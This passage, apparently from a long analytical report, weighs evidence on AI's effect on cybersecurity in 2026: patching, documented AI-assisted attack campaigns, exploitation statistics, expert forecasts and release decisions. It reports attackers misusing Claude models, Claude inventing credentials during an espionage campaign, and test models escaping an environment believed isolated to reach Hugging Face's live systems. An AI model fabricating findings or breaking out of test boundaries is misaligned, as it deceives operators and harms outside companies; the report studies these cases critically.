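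The calculation deliberately uses assumptions unfavorable to patching. Attackers ignore most patches, and VulnCheck has identified exploitation of only two of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic. A repair also continues to protect people after the first year. As attackers get better models, they become more likely to find an unpatched flaw without a patch to guide them, which strengthens the case for repairing it. The result is a reason to install patches faster, for example through automatic updates, not to leave flaws unrepaired.

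### Detection and response

AI can also help defenders detect and respond to intruders, which protects even organisations that patch late. There is much less evidence for this benefit. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case that Anthropic chose to publicise, and it doesn't show whether the bank's existing controls would have caught the fraud or how many other frauds the model missed.

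Security companies already use such systems. Cloudflare (2026) describes a team of AI agents that examine security alerts and send recommendations to human analysts. Ordinary software collects the evidence and the models only interpret it. This should make invented evidence less likely, but the design alone does not show whether it does.

A useful measurement would include the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate. Suppose 10 of 100,000 events in a company's records belong to a real intrusion. A system that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and analysts will have to find the 10 real events among them. Comparing how long break-ins go undiscovered with and without the AI would show whether they succeed.

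### The missing estimate of attacks prevented

In its updates, Anthropic counts flaws, reports and patches, but does not estimate how many attacks the patches prevented. Such an estimate would require the chance that attackers would have found and used each flaw, the number of victims they would have reached before someone else repaired it, and the loss to each victim. It would also have to subtract any attacks that the patches made possible.

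The number of campaigns prevented could vary widely depending on the share of flaws attackers would have used alone. If attackers would have used 0.5% of the 629 patched flaws, the repairs prevented about three campaigns, compared with about 63 if they would have used 10%. The two exploited CVEs in VulnCheck's records cannot establish that share, because they show which flaws attackers used after disclosure, not which they would have used without the repairs.

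Maintainers patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which shows that other people were finding some of the same flaws within months. This offers a clue to what attackers might find, but these people wanted the flaws repaired, and attackers may search different programs with different tools.

These records leave out flaws fixed before code ships, which may be the most useful repairs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners now use the model to check code before release. A flaw that a programmer removes at that stage gets no CVE and needs no patch, so attackers cannot find it by comparing versions of the software before and after a patch.

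Anthropic could gather better evidence as it extends access. It began with about 50 partners in April and added about 150 organisations in June. Comparing break-ins between these two groups would be misleading, because Anthropic chose partners for their importance and attackers may target them for the same reason. If a later round had more suitable applicants than places, Anthropic could choose among them at random. It could then count successful attacks over the following year on the applicants it accepted, those it turned away, and the customers who use each group's software.

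## Records of attacks that used AI

Victims seldom publish what investigators find, so most of the public record of attacks that used AI consists of cases that AI developers and security companies chose to describe. This makes the attacks harder to count, even though they leave traces, unlike attacks that repairs prevented.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

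Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but did not publish a calculation. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack, or between 1% and 14% of the combined time. The human share would be larger if it were measured by decisions about whom to attack and what to steal, since people made most of those.

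The estimate therefore measures the labour the group saved rather than any harm the model added. If "a handful" means five, the group got into one target in six. Nobody knows how many a human team would have got into with the same tools, most of which anyone could download. Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups might now be able to mount such attacks. This was a forecast, because the group it had observed was well funded and professionally run.

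Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the share of the work it attributed to people would leave out any checking they did elsewhere.

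Security researchers complained mainly that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the network addresses an attacker used, that let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. Anthropic also named no victims and did not explain how it had linked the group to China. It may have had good reasons to protect the victims and its detection methods, but outsiders could check little of what it reported.

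Much of what has appeared since also comes from Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski cite independent analysts who thought the tools were unsophisticated and that only the coordination of so many tasks at once was new. One of those analyses appeared four days after Anthropic's announcement, so it is very unlikely to rest on separate evidence. The general claim that attackers let AI agents run large parts of an intrusion has much better support, because Google and its incident-response company Mandiant have since found other groups doing it.

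### The attacks of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time Anthropic published indicators for several cases. One of these involved a suspected Russian espionage group, and Microsoft had described the same theft method two months earlier. The table lists four of the cases, with Anthropic's descriptions of the attackers.

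| Attacker | Organisations targeted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | Got into at least 14 |
| Suspected Russian state group | More than 20 | Stole email from at least eight organisations, and 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Took student data from one company and citizens' records from a government agency |
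| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days | Tried to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what a typical misuser achieves. It believes such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The activist's case is the strongest example of this, since one person got into a third of the targets and built a searchable database of people linked to a political movement. But lone hackers broke into badly protected websites before AI existed, and Anthropic has no comparable case of an activist working without AI.

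The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable, the models that had caused the alarm. The recorded harm therefore came from models that almost anyone could use, and restricting Mythos Preview could not have prevented it. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Attackers used stolen passwords and unpatched systems, as they had for years, but targeted many victims at once. Anthropic adds that more autonomous attacks are not necessarily worse, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

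Criminals attacked 30 companies in four days in a failed search for an unreleased model. Their attempt is a reason to take seriously the chance that a model under restricted release will leak, although one failure is little evidence of how large that chance is. In the worked example, withholding the model became better than restricting it once the chance of a leak passed about 41%.

### A crime group's zero-day

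In May 2026 Google announced what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular web-based tool for administering computers, so it was useful only to someone who already had a valid password. Google told the tool's maker, which released a patch.

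Google inferred from the exploit's code that the criminals had used a model, but did not see them using one. The code read like a textbook, with long explanations and an invented severity score. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini.

The code is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A criminal could find a flaw unaided and then ask a model to write the exploit. Google also argues that the flaw was a logic error, a kind of mistake that language models are good at noticing and fuzzers tend to miss. This makes it more likely that a model found the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

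Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors had probably also hindered it. The case therefore shows that criminals were able to use AI in this way by May 2026 and intended to, but not that they did much damage with it. It also suggests that investigators are likely to miss AI use by more careful groups, which would delete the model's explanations before using the code.

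### From part of an attack to all of it

As of early September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The closest case was in the second quarter of the year, when a criminal used a coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

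Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found an AI agent on a server that also held data stolen from victims. The agent studied newly released patches, wrote exploits for the flaws they fixed and launched them without human involvement. Comments in Russian called the project a pilot, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

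This is the attack on late patchers that Murphy and Stone had feared, carried out entirely by a machine, though a person still had to build the system and choose what it should look for. Google does not say how many websites it broke into. Google also found that the attack software now in circulation sacrifices stealth for speed, which makes it easier to detect, but it expects the software to become stealthier.

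Google found this system because its operator had left the server open to the internet. An open server also led Google to a system it described in September, which was managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Investigators learn most about attackers who make mistakes, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented in the public cases.

### What a developer can see

In June 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the largest developer-run study of AI misuse. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software. Using Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network was the strongest sign of a high-risk attacker, and only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had done so.

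The researchers gave each account a risk score based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model had contributed and how much harm might follow. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, and the study does not count successful attacks.

Better detection could produce the same rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 500 minor and 500 serious misusers were active in each half of the year, and Anthropic always caught half of the minor ones. If it caught 25% of the serious ones in the first half and 64% in the second, their share of banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56% even though the attackers had not changed. The researchers did see more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered, which suggests that some of the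 rise was real, but the shifts were modest. The researchers also counted only accounts with enough detail to classify, and attackers who ask for more help leave more detail.

An AI developer sees only the misuse it detects on its own service. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* mentions a Chinese-linked group that attacked American medical facilities and ran a model on cloud computers it had broken into, where no AI developer could have seen its requests. Anyone with enough computing power can also run an open-weight model without the developer seeing how it is used.

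Stolen accounts also hide misuse. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the attacks were mixed in with the customers' ordinary traffic. Mandiant has seen thieves run up more than $100,000 of AI charges on a victim's account in one day. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, underground shops resell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

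Criminals who can buy stolen access to a leading model from these shops have little reason to buy AI products made for criminals, and 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude Code. This helps explain why researchers who studied crime forums up to the end of 2025 found that specialised criminal AI products had had little effect. Weak demand for these products is therefore poor evidence that criminals gain little from AI. The forum study also ended before the models of 2026 appeared.

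### Counting exploited vulnerabilities

Statistics on exploited vulnerabilities avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on one developer's view. VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, based on reports from many organisations. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) checked 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI against this list. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Garrity concluded that AI's effect had been "real but modest" and that the available evidence did not justify the alarm.

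The 1.3% reflects how people found flaws, not how attackers later exploited them, so it does not measure how many attacks used AI. If AI agents broke into a thousand companies next month through flaws that humans discovered years ago, the figure would not change. It also leaves out any flaw that criminals find with AI and keep secret. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly go after known flaws that nobody has fixed, but faster and at larger scale. Most of those attacks would not show up in the 1.3%.

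A low figure could even reflect defensive success, since most of the 1,061 flaws came from people who wanted them fixed. The comparison with other vulnerabilities is also not quite fair. The 1.4% is the number of flaws added to the list in those six months, including old ones, divided by the number published in the same period. Flaws found with AI are mostly recent, so attackers have had less time to use them. Equal rates might therefore mean that attackers use AI-found flaws slightly more readily, but with only 14 cases, the true rate for these flaws could plausibly be between 0.8% and 2.2%.

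Garrity also found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. AI does not explain the details of this drop well. If attackers were using AI to turn fresh patches into exploits, more flaws should have come under attack in the first month. About 200 did, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The share that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

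The change was among flaws attacked later, and a fairly small number of them could explain it. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the half-year. If about 200 were attacked in the first month, only about 50 more were attacked between then and day 80, or one a day. At that rate, the whole fall in the median could be explained by some 40 flaws being attacked before day 80 instead of after day 120.

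Other measures of speed give very different numbers. Google's average for 2025 was minus 7 days, while VulnCheck's median for the same year was 120 days. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) credits AI with cutting the time from months to hours. These figures cover different flaws and count from different starting points, so trends are meaningful only within a single series.

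VulnCheck's figures also end in June, after at most a few months of public access to models like GPT-5.5. Google's later data show more change, with disclosed flaws and exploits both nearly doubling between January and August 2026. Attackers used an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. If zero-days arrived independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 would occur about once in 450 months, so the August jump was probably not just chance. But a single group can use several zero-days in one campaign, and Google's count does not show which ones involved AI.

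Counting published exploits has become less useful because many do not work. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out in October, hundreds of AI-written exploits appeared online that failed when people tried them. These exploits still did some harm because defenders had to check each one.

### Tests that reached real companies

The clearest evidence that models can break into real companies came from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards when they got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company had told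 its models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Google also confirmed that its models had entered companies' systems during a test.

Woodward and Rogoyski reject many newspapers' description of OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue", because the models followed their instructions to find a way through a computer system and OpenAI had failed to enforce any boundary. California's attorney general also held OpenAI responsible. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, the state sued the company in November, alleging inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

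The Hugging Face incident is in one way stronger evidence of ability than any cyber range, because the company had real defences, nobody had planted a flaw for the models to find, and no experienced criminal was guiding them. But it doesn't show how often the models would succeed. Nobody outside the developers knows how many test runs might have escaped and did not, so the success rate could be one in ten or one in ten thousand.

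The incidents are not evidence of criminal use. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that an ordinary customer would face, so a criminal with a normal account could not simply repeat what the models did, though one with a stolen copy might be able to. The worked example scored withholding a model as zero, which leaves out a risk seen in these incidents. Models that developers were still testing put these companies' systems at risk, and keeping such a model from the public does not remove that risk.

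### How long harm can stay hidden

Even when somebody detects an attack, the public may not hear about it for months:

| Attack | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code | Detected in mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 2 months |
| Theft of thousands of credentials in six hours | April to June 2026 | Early September 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
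| Attacks with a freely available AI framework, in an FBI warning | From August 2026 or earlier | 13 November 2026 | At least 2 months |
| Break-ins in Verizon's 2026 study | Up to October 2025 | 19 May 2026 | At least 6 months |

These delays are for attacks that were discovered, so they understate how long an attack can stay hidden. If Verizon keeps the same schedule, its first report to include the months after Mythos Preview will appear in May 2027.

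The table below shows the probability that a model lets attackers break into well-defended systems, given a period without reported attacks. It assumes that the developer released the model to everyone and that the probability at release was 30%, as in the worked example. It also assumes that if the model does let attackers break in, evidence takes six months on average to become public, and that investigators may never connect the attacks with the model.

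| Chance that investigators ever trace the attacks to the model | After 2 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 60% | 26% | 21% | 17% |
| 20% | 29% | 27% | 26% |

Two months without a recorded attack change the risk little in any row. A year without one brings the risk below the 10% threshold for general release only if investigators always trace the attacks to the model eventually. Nobody knows which row is most accurate, but the lower rows should be taken seriously because Google had to infer the use of AI from a program's style, and a developer cannot see an open model running on someone else's computer.

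Hultquist told ITPro that "all threat actors" can now be assumed to use AI in some way. This is an assumption, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, investigators will soon have no attackers who don't use AI to compare with those who do. They would then have to look at the total harm from cyberattacks, which also changes for many other reasons.

The table covers the case where attackers have access to the model. When a developer restricts access, a lack of known attacks is much weaker evidence about what would happen after general release. The lack of known attacks using Mythos up to August 2026 is modest evidence that Anthropic's restrictions and safeguards worked, but hardly any evidence that the model would have been harmless without them.

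A lack of reported attacks is also stronger evidence of safety for some kinds of harm than for others. An attack like WannaCry is noticed within days. If evidence of such an attack took two weeks on average to appear and investigators always traced it to the model, two months without any would cut a 30% risk to less than 1%. Spies try to remain unnoticed, and a government that discovers them may keep the discovery secret. The bottom row of the table therefore fits espionage better, and in that row a whole year without reports lowers the risk only from 30% to 26%.

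## What experts and official bodies judge

Some questions about releasing a model cannot be answered from tests or attack records. For example, nobody has measured how many hospitals could install twice as many patches each month, or how readily criminals would give up methods that already pay. People who run hospital networks or investigate criminals can still make informed estimates. Readers can judge such an estimate better if they know who made it, what evidence it was based on and what result would have proved it wrong.

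### Three official judgements

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) concluded that it was uncertain whether AI would benefit attackers or defenders more. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, reviewed the text, but the independent writing team had the final say.

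The writers thought AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and faked voices and videos, because models can plainly do this work and several sources had caught attackers using them. They thought AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably less important than other causes.

They used only evidence published before December 2025, so their conclusion neither supports nor contradicts the claims about Mythos Preview. They wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish, but later in 2026 Google found an agent that wrote exploits and launched them without human involvement.

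The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026) takes a firmer position. It concludes that advances in AI are "likely to favor attackers" in the near term and "may" favour defenders in the longer term, if governments and companies invest enough. It argues, as Guo and colleagues did in 2025, that AI speeds up attackers' work more than defenders', because defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and avoid interrupting services. No benchmark measures that difference, so the judgement of people who know the work is useful.

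The document mainly presents the views of three people, although it carries the name of a respected institution. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, Galvin (2026) identifies the three as Giovanni Vigna and Nadya Bliss, who direct university research institutes, and Paul England, a former Microsoft engineer. Five outside reviewers commented on a draft, but the National Academies says they were not asked to endorse the conclusions and did not see the final version. The format also excludes formal findings and recommendations.

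The three authors give no probabilities, and they acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in cybersecurity. To support their claim that AI shortens attackers' work, they cite a security company's report on a single attacker. Their reasoning is sensible, but they sound more confident than their evidence justifies.

The third judgement came on 22 June from cybersecurity leaders in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), six officials warn that the most advanced models will transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They expect AI to improve defence "over time" but think it is already making attacks faster and easier.

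The officials give no data, sources or probabilities, and they do not say what they expect to happen within those months, so nobody could later show that they were wrong. Intelligence agencies may know about attacks they cannot discuss, but readers cannot tell whether the warning is based on secret evidence or on public company announcements.

Much of the officials' advice is worth following even if their forecast is wrong. They tell organisations to patch faster, disconnect systems that do not need to be online, replace unsupported software and rehearse their response to a break-in. A government would need much more evidence to use the statement as grounds for restricting a model.

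### Practitioners and policymakers

On 20 May, Reuters reporter Vicens described a split over Mythos Preview. The White House was considering rules for releasing new models, but many people in cybersecurity thought the alarm was overstated. Isaac Evans, the head of Semgrep, called Mythos Preview "a real technical advance" but thought the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about the model's effect on real attacks.

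Some practitioners argue that the need to find new flaws seldom holds attackers back. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, told Reuters that most threats still did not use AI and that some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour. A researcher with early access to Mythos Preview said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle.

Suppose a gang spends ten working days on each victim, two finding a way in and eight stealing data, negotiating and moving the money. A model that cuts the two days to nothing lets the gang attack only 25% more victims in the same time. Someone who has investigated such gangs will know about the other eight days, which a person who has read only benchmark scores could miss.

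But this argument is based on the obstacles attackers face today, and AI may remove some of those too. The same researcher said Mythos Preview found more flaws from weaker instructions, so its users need less skill. The model also needed a lot of computing power and carefully built software around it, but an executive at the financial company State Street expected somebody to solve those problems "pretty quickly".

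Policymakers have to plan for a time when more people have the model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) estimated that adversaries could match Mythos Preview by November 2026, because Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones in general ability. In October, Epoch AI estimated a similar lag of 6 to 7 months for open models' hacking ability.

IAPS worries most about flaws like the one found in 2021 in Log4j, a component used in so much software that the flaw suddenly put millions of systems at risk. If AI doubled or tripled the number of such flaws, organisations could not patch them fast enough. IAPS cites a survey of 150 industrial equipment operators in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly.

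Practitioners' experience is a poor guide to rare, very large losses. If a flaw had a 2% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the average loss would be $2 billion a year. But someone who had worked in security for 20 years would have about a two-in-three chance of never having seen it.

Policymakers can make the opposite mistake, since a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any measure, so it is reasonable to ask them how the loss would happen. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, asked this in September about a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had written that within 6 to 12 months AI agents could hijack enough computers to take over the whole internet. Martin called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain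 how the attack would work, last or escape the police.

Some sceptics are overconfident too. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need very expensive machines found only in data centres. That is a good reason to doubt that such a model could spread across home computers. But attackers have already run AI models on cloud computers they had broken into, so the need for expensive machines does not make the chance zero.

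The two sides were mostly answering different questions. Evans asked what attackers could do with the model in 2026, and IAPS asked what would happen once rivals and hostile states had it too. A government could agree with Evans that there was no emergency in May and still spend money on patching before November. The split also didn't strictly follow profession, because Martin had spent years advising ministers.

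### Questions that mix different things

Surveys cover more people than a news report can quote, but many of their questions are hard to interpret. The security company Bitdefender surveyed security professionals, and slightly more than half thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Someone can hold that view and still think the alarm about Mythos Preview was overstated.

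In a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 78% of organisations reported "confirmed or suspected" attacks that used AI. Because this figure combines the two, the share with confirmed attacks could be much lower.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT survey, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. One of the 24 risks combined cyberattacks with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so the results don't show how much of the concern was about cyberattacks.

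A question about future harm also combines beliefs about a model's ability, who will obtain it and what they will do with it. This invented example shows why two people who give the same answer may not agree:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| The model can break into defended systems | 80% | 20% |
| If so, criminals obtain it within a year | 50% | 100% |
| If they do, losses rise sharply | 30% | 60% |
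| All three happen | 12% | 12% |

If an outside test then proves that the model can break into defended systems, the first expert's answer rises to 15% and the second's to 60%. A survey that recorded only the last row would not have shown that the experts disagreed, and readers could not have used it to predict how either would respond to the test.

### Forecasts of money and attacks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from a clearer question. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked experts to predict the losses from cybercrime that victims would report to the FBI. The experts came from a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, which had 339 members when it began, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They made one forecast for slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable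 assistant, and another for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The median forecasts, with half the answers above and half below, were:

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

With rapid progress, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031.

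Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion, growing about 27% a year. If that rate continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the experts' median forecast for rapid AI progress. The experts therefore expected growth to slow in both cases, and the $24 billion they attributed to faster AI is smaller than the uncertainty about how large losses would be without it.

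Many of them named fraud, including deepfakes and personalised messages, as a main cause of future losses. Criminals do not need a model that finds software flaws to commit fraud, so keeping such a model from the public would not prevent much of this harm. The forecasts cannot replace the −40 in the worked example because they compare two worlds with different AI progress, rather than the effects of releasing or restricting one model.

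In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people made 327 forecasts about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count as significant, but attacks by ordinary criminals and pure espionage did not qualify. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that the combined estimate was about 20% in mid-January and 15% a month later, while one forecaster had put the chance at 2%. The combined estimate ended at 4%, and the answer was no.

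The outcome seems to favour the sceptic, but only slightly. The absence of an attack was 98% likely under the 2% forecast and 85% likely under the 15% forecast, a ratio of only 1.15. The final 4% forecast deserves little credit, because the chance of an event before a deadline falls as the deadline approaches. Showing who forecasts well would take dozens of such questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Specialists were about as accurate as people chosen for their record of good forecasts. Knowing how ransomware gangs work, likewise, does not necessarily make someone better at forecasting next year's losses.

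### Risk models based on expert estimates

Researchers can divide an attack into parts and ask experts about each part, rather than asking for one overall number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, using a model with ten risk factors. Experts estimate the value of each factor if AI could solve test tasks at each of five levels of difficulty, so each expert makes 50 estimates.

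Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their reasons. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them in a second round. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that this procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. A reader who disagrees with one estimate can also change it and see the effect on the total.

Only nine cybersecurity experts took part, and the researchers chose them because they were available, so another nine might have given quite different answers. Small errors can also compound. If a model multiplies ten factors and the experts overestimate each by 20%, the result will be about six times too high. The process takes weeks or months, long enough for a new AI model to appear.

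To save time, some researchers use AI models in place of human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings and had a positive bias. Running the same model ten times also does not produce ten independent judgments, because every run relies on the same training data.

### Ten opinions from one source

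Human experts can also rely on the same source. In the worked example, a developer's announcement raised the probability that its claim was true from 30% to about 44%. Suppose ten experts read the announcement, and each tells a minister that the claim is probably true. If the minister treated each opinion as separate evidence as strong as the announcement, the minister's estimate would rise above 99%. But if the experts only read and believed the announcement, their opinions add no new evidence, and the estimate should stay at 44%.

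Similarly, Bengio and colleagues, IAPS and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, in the background to its question, all repeated Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign. Because all three took the figure from Anthropic, they don't independently confirm it. The National Academies and IAPS also appear to rely on the same case, in which one attacker used AI to break into nine government bodies.

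Most experts do more than repeat an announcement, so their opinions are partly independent. The correlation between their errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten experts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones, and adding ninety more barely improves it. A panel of 100 people who have read the same five announcements can therefore be less informative than three people who have each tested the model.

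Employers' interests can also make experts err in the same direction. Evans and Kaiser, for example, both work for companies that sell security products. The National Academies document reports that its authors have no competing interests, which removes one reason for doubt but does not make their sources independent.

A minister could deal with much of this by asking each expert which evidence they had examined themselves. AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, and curl's maintainers checked the flaws the model reported in their code. Their opinions are separate evidence because a mistake in Anthropic's announcement would not have changed what they found.

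## Deployment decisions taken before the claims were settled

In 2026, developers and governments made at least five major decisions about powerful models while outsiders were still checking the claims behind them. OpenAI added safeguards to models it could not show were dangerous. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners, and the US government later barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Late in the year, a US intelligence agency reportedly asked two companies to pause their research on breaking encryption.

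### Safeguards without proof of danger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sorts models into levels. According to Machine Herald (2026), a model at the High level in cybersecurity removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, which it might do by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. At the Critical level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

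No test score corresponds exactly to either level. A "reasonably hardened" target could be a careful small business or a bank, and a model might succeed against only one of them. Someone at the company has to judge whether the results amount to High.

OpenAI's system cards record these judgements. OpenAI rated its programming model GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable but below High. In February 2026, it had no "definitive evidence" that the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model to receive the same safeguards.

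This approach reasonably puts the burden of proof on whoever says a model is safe. Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, as AISI's experience with Cooling Tower showed, so a developer that waited for definitive evidence would often act late.

The weakness of "cannot rule out" is that it gives no probability. A developer that cannot rule out a danger might think it 2% or 50% likely, and outsiders need to know which because the best release decision depends on it. In the worked example, suppose that safeguards prevent three quarters of the harm from general release but lose 2 units of benefit by refusing legitimate requests. General release with safeguards then scores 8 if the claim is false and −10 if it is true. It beats both restriction and general release without safeguards when the probability that the claim is true is between about 6% and 15%. Below about 6%, the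 benefit lost to refusals exceeds the expected harm that the safeguards prevent.

### Vetted access at OpenAI

Defenders can get past some of these refusals by joining OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which verifies their identity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of 7 May. Its example is a defender who wants an exploit for a published flaw to check that a patch works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a safer alternative, such as a scan for the affected version. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a practice server to run it on, but won't use it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also use the exploit on a live system, but at that date only selected defenders of critical infrastructure could use the model.

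OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and it is not much more capable. The access levels therefore differ mostly in how far the company trusts the user, which makes vetting users as important as the model. A request to attack a server looks the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed to it. OpenAI says wider access will depend on better ways to confirm who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

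From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing. Stolen access is a real danger, since the French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September cases relied entirely on keys stolen from customers. But people who cannot easily prove their identity or profession, such as students and anonymous researchers, may still have their requests refused.

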